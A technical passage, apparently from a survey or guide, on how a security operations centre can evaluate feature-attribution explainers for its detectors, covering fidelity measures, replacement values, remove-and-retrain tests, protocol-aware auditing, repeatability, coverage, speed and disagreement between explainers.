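Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, reused the three tests from LEMNA on a detector with a built-in explanation. Their system, XSEC, works as follows:

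1. During training it learns ten prototypes for each class. A prototype is a list of numbers that represents a typical pattern, and each has a mask that selects some of the input features.
2. For a new input, it applies each mask, converts the selected features into a list of numbers, and measures how similar that list is to the prototype.
3. It calculates the verdict from all the similarities.
4. For the explanation, it takes the few best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity: $w = \sum_j s_j m_j$.

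If a model first selects passages and then predicts from them alone, DeYoung and colleagues treat it as faithful by construction, because we know which text it used. XSEC comes close to this, but its explanation can still be wrong. Its verdict depends on every prototype, while the explanation covers only a few. Each mask also gives practically the same weight to all the features it selects. If a mask selected M, D and N, and the rest of the network ignored N, the explanation would still give N as much credit as M.

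The researchers tested XSEC on five data sets, covering PDF malware, phishing sites, network intrusions, Windows malware and network attacks. Its accuracy averaged 97.33% and was usually a little lower than that of ordinary networks. The gap in accuracy was largest for phishing, where XSEC wrongly flagged 7.1% of legitimate sites, compared with 3.1% for the best ordinary network.

Shreekumar and colleagues changed the deduction test by giving the selected features random values instead of zeros. They published the fidelity results as curves. XSEC did best in the synthetic test on three of the five data sets and in the augmentation test on one. In the deduction test the best method was Occlusion, which changes parts of the input and records what happens to the output. Its success isn't surprising, because the test does nearly the same thing. According to the researchers, XSEC consistently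 beat LIME, SHAP and plain gradients, but they don't say the same of Integrated Gradients.

These comparisons may also involve different detectors. In a case study, the researchers ran LIME and SHAP on an ordinary network, while XSEC explained its own predictions, and the fidelity tests presumably used the same setup. If XSEC's masks leave out many features, randomising those features can't change its prediction, so it will do better in the synthetic test even if its explanations are no more accurate than SHAP's.

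The case study concerns a network feature called minimum time to live, which reflects the route a packet has taken and the settings of the machine that sent it. Most benign traffic in the data had the value 31, while attacks typically had higher values, such as 254. XSEC ranked this feature in its top three for both examples, while LIME ranked it 10th and 31st, and SHAP 8th and 10th. Shreekumar and colleagues count this in XSEC's favour, but LIME and SHAP were explaining the other network, which may have relied on the feature less, in which case their lower rankings were correct. The feature also looks very much like an artefact. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern is specific to this data set, and XSEC classified one benign connection as malicious because the value was 254.

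On fidelity, the 2026 results are compatible with the 2019 ranking but add little support for it. SHAP did poorly again, but LRP was not among the methods tested, and without published figures for the curves the gap between Integrated Gradients and the rest is hard to judge. On sparsity the order changed. SHAP was sparser than Integrated Gradients on four of the five data sets, and LEMNA was sparser on all three that it could handle. For PDF malware, which both teams tested, the scores were:

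| Explainer | Sparsity, 2019 | Sparsity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.858 | 0.904 |
| SHAP | 0.716 | 0.942 |
| LEMNA | 0.727 | 0.970 |
| XSEC | – | 0.909 |

LEMNA may have risen because Shreekumar and colleagues used its published code. Software can't explain SHAP's result, since both teams used SHAP's published code, though perhaps with different settings. The teams also prepared the features differently, using yes/no values in 2019 and values rescaled to an average of zero in 2026. For a SOC with access to its detector's weights, Integrated Gradients is still a sensible first candidate because of its fidelity scores, though it doesn't reliably give the shortest explanations.

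## Choosing a fidelity measure when the measures disagree

Integrated Gradients did well in removal tests with fixed replacement values such as zero, but changing the replacement value or the fidelity measure can change how the same explainers rank. A SOC therefore has to decide what removing a feature should mean before it compares explainers.

### How the replacement value changes the ranking

In the worked alert, replacing S with zero lowers the score by 0.50, and replacing M with zero lowers it by 0.25. Suppose the tester instead replaces each removed feature with a value drawn from past alerts, of which 60% have S, 10% have M and 10% have D. S is still present in 60% of the draws, so removing it lowers the score by 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 on average. Removing M lowers it by 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225 on average, so M now ranks above S.

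The tester could also redraw the feature's value only from alerts that match this one on the other three features. Suppose half of the alerts with M, D and N also have S, and 80% of the alerts with D, N and S also have M.

| Removed feature | Zero | Redrawn from all past alerts | Redrawn from matching alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| M | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.05 |

Sarpong and Commey list these three definitions of an absent feature, and note that the second and third agree only when the features are independent. All three are legitimate, but they measure different things. Setting a feature to zero compares the alert with one in which the feature is switched off. Redrawing it from all alerts compares the alert with a typical one, and since most alerts already come from sensor 7, S explains little of the difference. Redrawing it from matching alerts shows what the feature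 adds to the other three. M adds little because a script usually accompanies the other three.

When values are redrawn from all alerts and only the top feature is tested, explanation A, which ranks M first, beats explanation B, which ranks S first. A SOC using this test would choose the explanation that hides the artefact. With two features removed, B is ahead again, by 0.425 to 0.33. S loses first place in the one-feature test whenever sensor 7 supplies more than 55% of past alerts, so that test gets worse at detecting an artefact as the artefact becomes more common.

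The averages also don't show how often the verdict changes. When the tester redraws S, the score is either 0.90 or 0.40, and the alarm stops in 40% of the draws. Redrawing M never stops the alarm, because the score can't fall below 0.65. A tester who counted changed verdicts would rank S first under all three definitions.

The same sensitivity affects image models. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that in tests that delete or restore features, the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the value that replaces the deleted features.

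### Inputs that cannot exist

Some replacement values produce traffic that could not exist on any network. For example, a connection's packets might have a mean length of 400 bytes and a maximum of 1,500. If the tester replaces the maximum with an average of 300 from the training data, the mean is larger than the maximum.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of rules that such inputs break. Each feature must have a permitted value, so a duration can't be negative. Related features, such as the packet lengths, must be in the right order. Some features apply only to certain protocols, so flags for TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, must be zero on non-TCP traffic. Calculated features must match the values they are calculated from, so a stored range must equal the maximum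 minus the minimum.

Broken rules matter because a detector's scores on impossible inputs are largely accidental. Here are two detectors that use only the protocol and the SYN flag, which marks a request to open a TCP connection:

| Connection | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not TCP, no SYN flag | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| TCP, no SYN flag | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| TCP with SYN flag | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Not TCP, with SYN flag (impossible) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

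The two detectors agree on all traffic that can exist. To explain an alert for a TCP connection with the SYN flag, a tester removes the protocol by setting it to zero, which creates an impossible input, a SYN flag without TCP. Detector 1's score stays at 0.90 and detector 2's falls to 0.10, so the protocol appears irrelevant to detector 1 and decisive for detector 2. Shapley explanations have the same problem, because with an all-zero baseline the protocol's value is 0 for detector 1 and 0.40 for detector 2.

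El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if an explainer queries the model only on valid inputs, two models that give the same outputs on those inputs must get the same explanation. The same holds for a fidelity measure. For methods that use gradients, the models' gradients must match as well as their outputs, because a gradient depends on how the output would change just outside the valid inputs.

A tester can repair the impossible input by clearing the SYN flag whenever the protocol isn't TCP. Both scores then fall to 0.10. But two features have now changed, so the test can't separate the protocol's contribution to the 0.80 fall from the flag's.

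### Retraining after removal

A model may also do badly on altered inputs simply because it has never seen anything like them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to fix this with ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Explain every input in the training and test data.
2. In each input, replace a fixed share of the features, starting with those the explainer ranks highest.
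3. Train a new model from random weights on the altered training data, and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat the training several times, and compare the result with the accuracy after removing features at random.

If the explainer works, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal.

On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the network was 76.68% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of each picture's pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore probably came from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information. Under ROAR, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal. Only two methods, both of which combine explanations of many noisy copies of the input, clearly beat it.

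ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered data sets to test 18 methods on three image collections, and trained five networks for each setting. A more serious drawback for a SOC is that ROAR tests a new model instead of the detector in use. Suppose the tester removes S from all the training data in the worked example. If M and D separate attacks from benign events almost as well, the retrained detector will be almost as accurate as the original. Explanation B would then score poorly even though it correctly named the feature that the original detector relied on. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. ROAR also gives one score for the explainer as a whole and none for individual alerts.

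Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw. The pattern of removed features can itself reveal the class. In their example, a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explainer highlights the object, so the tester blanks out that side, and the retrained classifier learns to use the position of the blank instead. Accuracy stays high, so the good explainer gets a bad score.

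Write $C$ for the class, $K$ for the pattern of removed features and $x'$ for the altered input. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Rong and colleagues show that

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid K) + I(C; K) - I(C; K \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining features, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information the pattern of blanks gives about the class, and the third cancels the second if the model can't detect the pattern.

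Suppose half of all events are malicious, the explainer always picks S in malicious events and N in benign ones, and the remaining features don't help tell the two apart. The first term is then 0 and the second is 1 bit. If the tester replaces each blanked value with −1, the −1s show which features were blanked, so the third term is 0 and the retrained detector can be right every time. If the replacement values hide the pattern completely, the third term is 1 bit and the total is 0, which is correct. For yes/no features, replacing blanked values with averages is as bad as using −1, because no real event has a value such as 0.6 for "came from sensor 7".

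Rong and colleagues' revision, ROAD (remove and debias), fills in removed pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the gaps hard to spot. They report that this makes the ranking of explainers depend much less on whether the tester removes the most or the least relevant pixels first. They also found that skipping retraining reduces computation by up to 99% without significantly changing the results.

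ROAD relies on neighbouring pixels resembling each other, but an alert's features have no such neighbours. To use ROAD, a SOC would have to predict each removed feature from the others and then check the result against the protocol rules. Even on images, the scores need careful interpretation, because *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry attribution maps.

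### Scoring explanations on recorded events

A tester can avoid impossible inputs altogether by using events that the SOC has already recorded. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two scores of this kind. Consistency is the share of events with the same explanation that get the same verdict. Sufficiency is the share of events that fit the explanation and get the same verdict, even if the explainer gave some of them a different explanation. (DeYoung and colleagues use "sufficiency" for a fall in the score, where lower is better. Here higher is better.)

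One explanation of the worked alert is "a script ran and the machine contacted a new domain." Suppose 200 past events have both features, and 120 of them came from sensor 7. The detector raised an alarm only on those 120, because the two features score 0.40 without sensor 7. The explanation's sufficiency is therefore 120/200, or 0.60. The explanation "it came from sensor 7" has a sufficiency of 1.00, because that feature alone is always enough to raise an alarm.

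These scores depend on the data. If sensor 7 supplied 190 of the 200 events, the first explanation's sufficiency would rise to 0.95 with no change in the detector. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this and say testers may have to measure fidelity again in each new setting.

Perfect consistency also doesn't guarantee that the attributions are right. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its attributions add up to the score minus a constant, so two events with the same attributions must have the same score. But an explainer that gave the whole 0.85 to N would be perfectly consistent for the same reason. The consistency test also needs many events that share an explanation, and long lists of attributions seldom match exactly, so it suits short rules better.

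### The protocol-aware audit

El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether restricting explainers to valid inputs changes the results in intrusion detection. They used four public data sets and three types of model: a neural network, a random forest, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They compared standard and protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

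To build each altered copy of an event, protocol-aware LIME samples a protocol from the training data, samples discrete features from training events with that protocol, adds noise to the continuous features, and then corrects any rule violations. It fits the usual linear formula to the model's scores for these copies. Protocol-aware SHAP fills in missing features from benign events, but only one of its variants corrects rule violations in the result. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the researchers replaced the all-zero baseline with a training event close to the decision threshold.

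Their fidelity score replaces top-ranked features with averages and correlates the size of the attributions with the fall in the model's score. Repeatability is the overlap between the top features from repeated runs, where 1 means identical sets. For LIME they found:

| Model | Data set | Fidelity, standard | Fidelity, protocol-aware | Repeatability, standard | Repeatability, protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
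| Neural network | NSL-KDD | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Neural network | CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Neural network | UNSW-NB15 | 0.19 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Neural network | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.49 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Random forest | NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Random forest | UNSW-NB15 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
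| Random forest | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | NSL-KDD | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| XGBoost | CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | UNSW-NB15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| XGBoost | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.31 | −0.07 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The fidelity score changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons, including all four for the neural network. In four of the five, it went from positive to negative. But El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed only how LIME builds its copies. Their fidelity measure still replaced features with averages, and they did not check whether the resulting inputs were valid. A negative score could mean that protocol-aware LIME misdescribes the network, or that it describes the network well on valid traffic but the measure tests it on invalid traffic. The audit does not show which explanation is correct.

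El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise the six settings where standard LIME was perfectly repeatable and the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575. In the other six, standard LIME averaged 0.31 and the protocol-aware version 0.58. So the protocol-aware version was about equally repeatable in both groups, while standard LIME was perfect on two data sets and poor on the other two. The perfect scores held for all three models, which may point to something in the set-up, such as a reused random seed. The researchers did not report the seeds or the number of runs.

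The other explainers changed less. On the neural network, SHAP had the highest average fidelity score and LIME the lowest in both the standard and protocol-aware versions, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT swapped places. Rank agreement averaged 0.366 among the protocol-aware configurations and 0.217 among the standard ones, although the two configurations that agreed most closely used the same network and the same rule for choosing the baseline.

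In another test, the researchers altered events to evade the network and then repaired them. Explanations from protocol-aware Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT changed less than those from the standard versions, but explanations from protocol-aware SHAP and LIME changed more on average. When the researchers used attributions from protocol-aware Integrated Gradients to decide which features to discard, they could drop 90.5% of them with a median loss of 0.89 percentage points in F1, a measure of detection quality. The protocol-aware versions are slower. LIME's takes 1.7 seconds per explanation, compared with about 0.1 for the standard version.

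El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. An input can satisfy every rule and still be a combination that never occurs or that no real packets could produce. They changed LIME's sampling and added the repair at the same time, so the effect of each change is unknown. They did not count how often the standard explainers broke the rules or test analysts' decisions. Their results give good reason to check whether a removal test creates impossible inputs, but only weak support for choosing the protocol-aware explainers.

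### Measures that rank explainers differently

Even with the replacement value fixed, fidelity measures may disagree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared removal tests and a correlation measure on one image network, using four explainers and an edge detector. They borrowed their checks from psychological testing, and treated each image as an examiner who ranks the explainers. Krippendorff's alpha shows how well the examiners agree:

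$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means random rankings.

Suppose a SOC compares two explainers and one of them scores higher on 70% of alerts. Two randomly chosen alerts then have different winners 42% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha is only 0.16. The SOC has good evidence that the first explainer is better on average, but little assurance that it will be better on the next alert. Which explainer is better may really vary from alert to alert, so a low alpha doesn't show that the measure is noisy. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the measures they tested could be unreliable for individual images and did not measure the same underlying property.

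Later studies have also found disagreement. *DocXEval* (2026) tested explainers on models that read documents. One measure had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with other fidelity measures, but infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of them and did not reliably distinguish between the explainers. Kalakoti and colleagues used monotonicity as one of their two fidelity scores on SOC alerts.

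An explainer can also rank features correctly but get the sizes of their effects wrong. Spieker and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on 16 models that predict house prices in California. When they changed the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features by the same amount, the top one had the larger effect in 94% of cases for both explainers. They then checked whether the effects of the top two features were in proportion to their attributions. SHAP failed this second check in 51% of cases and LIME in 33%, a difference the first check did not show.

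Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness (in DeYoung and colleagues' sense) can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A detector with two routes to an alarm shows how this happens. Let F mean many failed passwords and G a log-in from a new country:

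$$u = 0.05 + 0.85\max(MD,\, FG)$$

An alert with all four features scores 0.90. One explanation names M and D, the other M and F.

| | M and D | M and F |
|---|---|---|
| Score with only these features | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0 | 0.85 |
| Score without these features | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 | 0.85 |

M and D are enough to raise an alarm, but removing them does not stop it because the password route remains. Removing M and F blocks both routes, but those two features alone do not raise an alarm. Each explanation therefore gets the best possible score on one measure and the worst possible score on the other.

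Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because explanations are ambiguous. A list of features could mean that the verdict depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. They sort eight measures by the claim each tests: that the attributions predict changes in the score, that the score depends on the named features, or that the named features are enough to support it. On this view, the tester should ask which claim the reader will take from the explanation, rather than which measure is most accurate.

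They apply this to credit, where lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the principal reasons. Under the official guidance, lenders may compare an applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, which helps to settle the reference point. They found that they could justify some choices from the credit setting, but that others remained open. Their paper contains no experiment, and a vendor could abuse its argument by picking the question after seeing which measure favours the product. But the argument explains the two-route alarm better than the idea that one of the measures must be faulty.

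### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Testers can't answer some questions about a model from certain attributions, however carefully they choose a measure. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) proved this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They assume a fairly rich class of possible models, such as neural networks, and an attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, and linear means that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the models' attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions. Under these assumptions, someone who uses the attributions to infer how the model behaves near an input may do no better than random guessing.

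Suppose two detectors each use a single feature, the rate of outgoing data, and the alert has the maximum rate of 1. As the rate rises from 0 to 1, the first detector's score rises steadily from 0.40 to 0.90. The second's rises from 0.40 to 1.00 at a rate of 0.8, then falls to 0.90. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the total change in score, which is 0.50 for both detectors. But a slightly lower rate would reduce the first score and increase the second, so an analyst can't tell from the attribution which would happen.

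The theorems cover the worst case and what someone can infer from the attributions alone. They don't show that attributions are always uninformative, or that every explainer fails on every model. A tester who can rerun the detector at a rate of 0.95 will have the answer immediately.

### A rule for choosing

Before anyone compares explainers, the SOC should write down the question its analysts ask. It can then pick the measure and replacement value that match that question.

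| Analyst's question | Measure | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| What would have stopped this alarm? | Share of alerts whose verdict changes without the top features | The feature's value in a normal event, with dependent features repaired |
| Is the evidence on the screen enough for an alarm? | Share of recorded events with the same evidence that also raised an alarm | None, because the events are real |
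| Why did this alert score higher than others in the queue? | Correlation between the attributions and the falls in the score | Values redrawn from other alerts in the queue, with dependent features repaired |

ROAR is missing from the table because it shows which features carry information about attacks in the training data. That may interest someone designing a new detector, but it doesn't explain an alert from the current one.

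The SOC should also test the measure. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work that judged measures by how often they scored a faithful explanation above a random one. For the first question in the table, the right answer in the worked alert is S. With zeros, S scores above the other three features. With the average fall after redrawing from past alerts, S scores above N but below M and D, so that measure is unsuitable for this question. A SOC can run the same check on a detector with planted features before using the measure on real alerts.

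The results should include at least one other measure and one other replacement value. For the worked alert, the SOC would report that removing B's top feature stops the alarm and removing A's does not, but that A's top feature has a larger average effect (0.225 against 0.20) when values are redrawn from past alerts. The SOC would still choose B, because the averages are relevant to a different question. If two replacement values suit the question equally well but give different top-ranked explainers, the SOC should treat the comparison as undecided.

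## Checking repeatability, coverage and resistance to tampering

An explainer that scores well on average in the removal test may still list different features each time an analyst reopens the same alert, return nothing for some alerts, or take an hour on a large file. An attacker may also be able to make it misdescribe the detector. Average fidelity scores don't show these problems, so a SOC has to test for each separately.

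### Repeatability

To test repeatability, the tester runs the explainer several times on one alert, with a different random seed each time, and compares the top $k$ features. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the top features from runs $i$ and $j$, their overlap is

$$IS(i, j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

An overlap of 1 means both runs selected the same features. Two random selections of $k$ features from $d$ overlap by $k/d$ on average, so chance gives 0.07 for the top 10 of 135 features and 0.26 for the top 10 of 38.

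Warnecke and colleagues compared three runs on each of their four detectors in 2019, using the top 50 features for DAMD and the top 10 for the others:

| Explainer | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.040 | 0.446 |
| SHAP | 0.257 | 0.411 | 0.007 | 0.440 |
| LEMNA | 0.421 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.416 |
| Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

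The explainers in the last row do the same calculation every time. The other three rely on random altered copies of the input, and none of them reached 0.5. On DAMD, which takes up to about 520,000 Android bytecode instructions as input, two LIME runs shared only 2 of their top 50 features on average, and two SHAP runs shared fewer than one. LIME and LEMNA used only 500 copies, far too few to determine hundreds of thousands of coefficients, so their results depended mostly on which copies they drew.

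Shreekumar and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with two seeds and the top 10 features:

| Data | Features | Chance | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 135 | 0.07 | 0.116 | 0.170 | 0.381 |
| Windows malware | 100 | 0.10 | 0.192 | 0.229 | – |
| Network intrusions | 39 | 0.26 | 0.419 | 0.532 | 0.740 |
| Phishing sites | 38 | 0.26 | 0.559 | 0.771 | 0.704 |

Random explainers can exceed 0.5 when the input is short, although chance accounts for part of the improvement. On PDF malware, LIME was barely better than chance, while Warnecke and colleagues had measured 0.446 with the same number of features. Different settings may explain the gap. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found SHAP perfectly repeatable with a fixed, deterministic set-up. A SOC should measure repeatability in the configuration it plans to run.

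A low overlap is sometimes harmless. In the worked alert, S has a Shapley value of 0.50, and M and D are tied at 0.175. If sampling noise determines which of the two comes second, the top two features ($k = 2$) are S and M in half the runs and S and D in the other half. The average overlap is then 0.75, even though every run is nearly exact. The overlap would be 1 with $k = 1$ or $k = 3$, so the tester should try several values of $k$.

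Using more copies reduces the noise, but sampling error usually falls with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) either increased the number until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more copies than earlier work recommended.

A perfectly repeatable explanation can still be wrong. Plain gradients scored 1.000 for repeatability on DAMD, but removing the instructions they ranked highest barely changed the detector's score. An explainer that gave "M and D" for every alert would also score 1.000 for repeatability, as would any random explainer with a fixed seed. LIME lost its perfect scores on two intrusion data sets when El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed how it sampled traffic.

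Correlated features can cause the same error on every run. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) examined six accurate detectors and found that groups of features in Windows programs carry overlapping information. If $m$ groups reflect the same underlying factor and the detector uses only one, the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations gives that group $1/m$ of the credit and the rest to groups the detector doesn't use. Suppose every event from sensor 7 also has the tag "building B", which the detector doesn't use. This version of SHAP would give the tag half of the sensor's credit on every run.

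### Coverage

Warnecke and colleagues also asked whether an explainer returns a usable explanation for every possible input, a property they call completeness. SHAP, for example, failed to do so for one benign Android app, giving every feature a score of zero.

The problem comes from the altered copies that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA make by switching features off to see how the detector's verdict changes. Ideally, half the copies get the opposite verdict to the original, but Warnecke and colleagues found that 5% was sometimes enough, and they counted the inputs that reached that level. Where their paper gives more than one figure for the same quantity, the table shows them all.

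| Detector | Benign inputs that reached 5% | Malicious or vulnerable inputs that reached 5% | All inputs that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 31% (also 24.2% and 32.6%) | 97.1% | 66.3% |
| Mimicus+ | 73.5% | 98.9% | 14.2% |
| DAMD | 5.9% (also 2.8%) | 94.8% | 44.9% |
| VulDeePecker | 90.5% | 99.8% | 7.1% |

Benign inputs fail more often because switching features off seldom makes them look malicious. A few features are usually enough to make an input look malicious, so switching those off produces benign copies. The worked alert has 16 possible copies, and the 8 that keep S still raise an alarm, which is the ideal even split. An event with M, D and N but not S scores 0.40, and none of its 8 possible copies raises an alarm because removing features can only lower the score.

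An explainer that fits its formula to verdicts would get no information from those 8 copies, but one that fits scores could still use the drop from 0.40 to 0.15 when M is absent. The 5% condition is therefore only a warning that an explanation may be empty, and the table doesn't count the explanations that actually were.

The benign failures matter less in triage, because analysts mostly see inputs that the detector has flagged as malicious. They matter much more when someone investigates why the detector missed an attack.

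The tester should count errors, all-zero explanations and explanations that give every feature the same score, and report them separately for alarms and non-alarms. Warnecke and colleagues classify methods that read the network's weights as complete, but a plain gradient can still be zero where the detector's score has levelled off, so these methods need the same count. The sample should include very large, nearly empty and malformed inputs, because an attacker may submit one to get a useless explanation. Some software also can't handle certain tasks at all. LEMNA couldn't explain two of Shreekumar and colleagues' five data sets because they had more than two classes.

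### Speed

Warnecke and colleagues measured the following times in seconds per explanation, on a server without a graphics processor:

| Explainer | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.008 | 0.000008 | 0.011 | 0.0008 |
| LRP | 0.008 | 0.000002 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.00005 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.74 | 0.030 |
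| SHAP | 9.1 | 0.43 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| LEMNA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 690 | 6.1 |

The times for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are too low because they leave out creating the copies and running the detector on them. The first three explainers can process many inputs together. The tiny Mimicus+ figures come from explaining the whole data set in one batch, so explaining a single alert would take longer.

If a SOC wants an explanation ready for each of 10,000 alerts a day, SHAP would need about 25 hours on one such server, at 9.1 seconds per alert, and would fall behind. LIME would need about five minutes, at 0.031 seconds per alert, plus the time for the copies. If the explainer runs only when an analyst opens an alert, nine seconds is probably tolerable, but LEMNA's 690 seconds on DAMD is too long, and the largest file took about an hour.

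More recent timings on PDF files put these explainers in the same order. In 2026, Shreekumar and colleagues explained about 2,000 PDF files one at a time on a laptop. That works out to about 0.005 seconds per file for Integrated Gradients, 0.10 for LIME, 0.20 for SHAP and 1.1 for LEMNA. On network data, El-Mahmoud and colleagues' protocol-aware SHAP took between 0.25 and 2 seconds.

The tester should time the whole process, with as many copies as the repeatability test called for, and report the average time and the times for the slowest alerts. If the SOC sets a time limit, any explanation that exceeds it counts as a coverage failure.

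### When explainers disagree

A SOC might run two explainers on each alert and trust the result when they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. To judge whether methods agreed, they mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one said the scores could not be compared across methods.

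Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The last column compares the worked alert's explanation A (M, D, N, S) with explanation B (S, M, D, N). The first four measures use the top two features, and the other two use all four.

| Measure | What it records | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both name | 0.50 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both name in the same position | 0 |
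| Sign agreement | Share that both name with the same sign | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | −0.20 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.50 |

Random rankings would also average 0.50 on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement here, so those two figures are no sign of real agreement.

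The team then compared six explainers on models for tables, text and images. For a network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on at least some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it was measured on the top five of the seven features, where two random rankings would average 0.71. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. Agreement on images depended heavily on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large patches, while Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient had one of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

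Krishna and colleagues also asked how people resolve these conflicts. Of 14 participants who had met disagreement in their own work, seven used rules of thumb, such as relying on a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and only two used a measure such as fidelity. The sample is tiny and dates from 2022, but it suggests that showing analysts two conflicting explanations leaves them to resolve the conflict themselves.

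Explainers for intrusion detectors still disagreed in 2026. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of configurations on each of four data sets. The average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, and the top five features overlapped by 17% to 32%. Some pairs explained different models, which may use different features. But LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137 on the same neural network, so differences between models can't explain that disagreement.

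Much higher agreement figures also need checking. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS* reports that LIME and SHAP agreed on the top three features in 91.4% of 500 security decisions, and calls this strong evidence of consistency across models. However, in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), LIME explained a model that the paper says its version of SHAP could not handle. SHAP presumably explained a different model, and if so, the 91.4% doesn't show that either method's explanations were accurate.

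Explainers can agree because they share an assumption. The protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had rank correlations above 0.91 on three of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' data sets, but they explained the same network and chose their baseline by the same rule. If the baseline hid an artefact, both would miss it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also describes how developers can adjust the amount of disagreement between explainers while training a model. A model trained for more agreement may actually be easier to explain, but only a fidelity test can show that.

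Disagreement between explainers is more informative when they are meant to compute the same thing. If two programs estimate Shapley values for one alert with the same baseline and get clearly different answers, at least one is wrong, but if their baselines differ, both may be right. Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing how each defines a missing feature.

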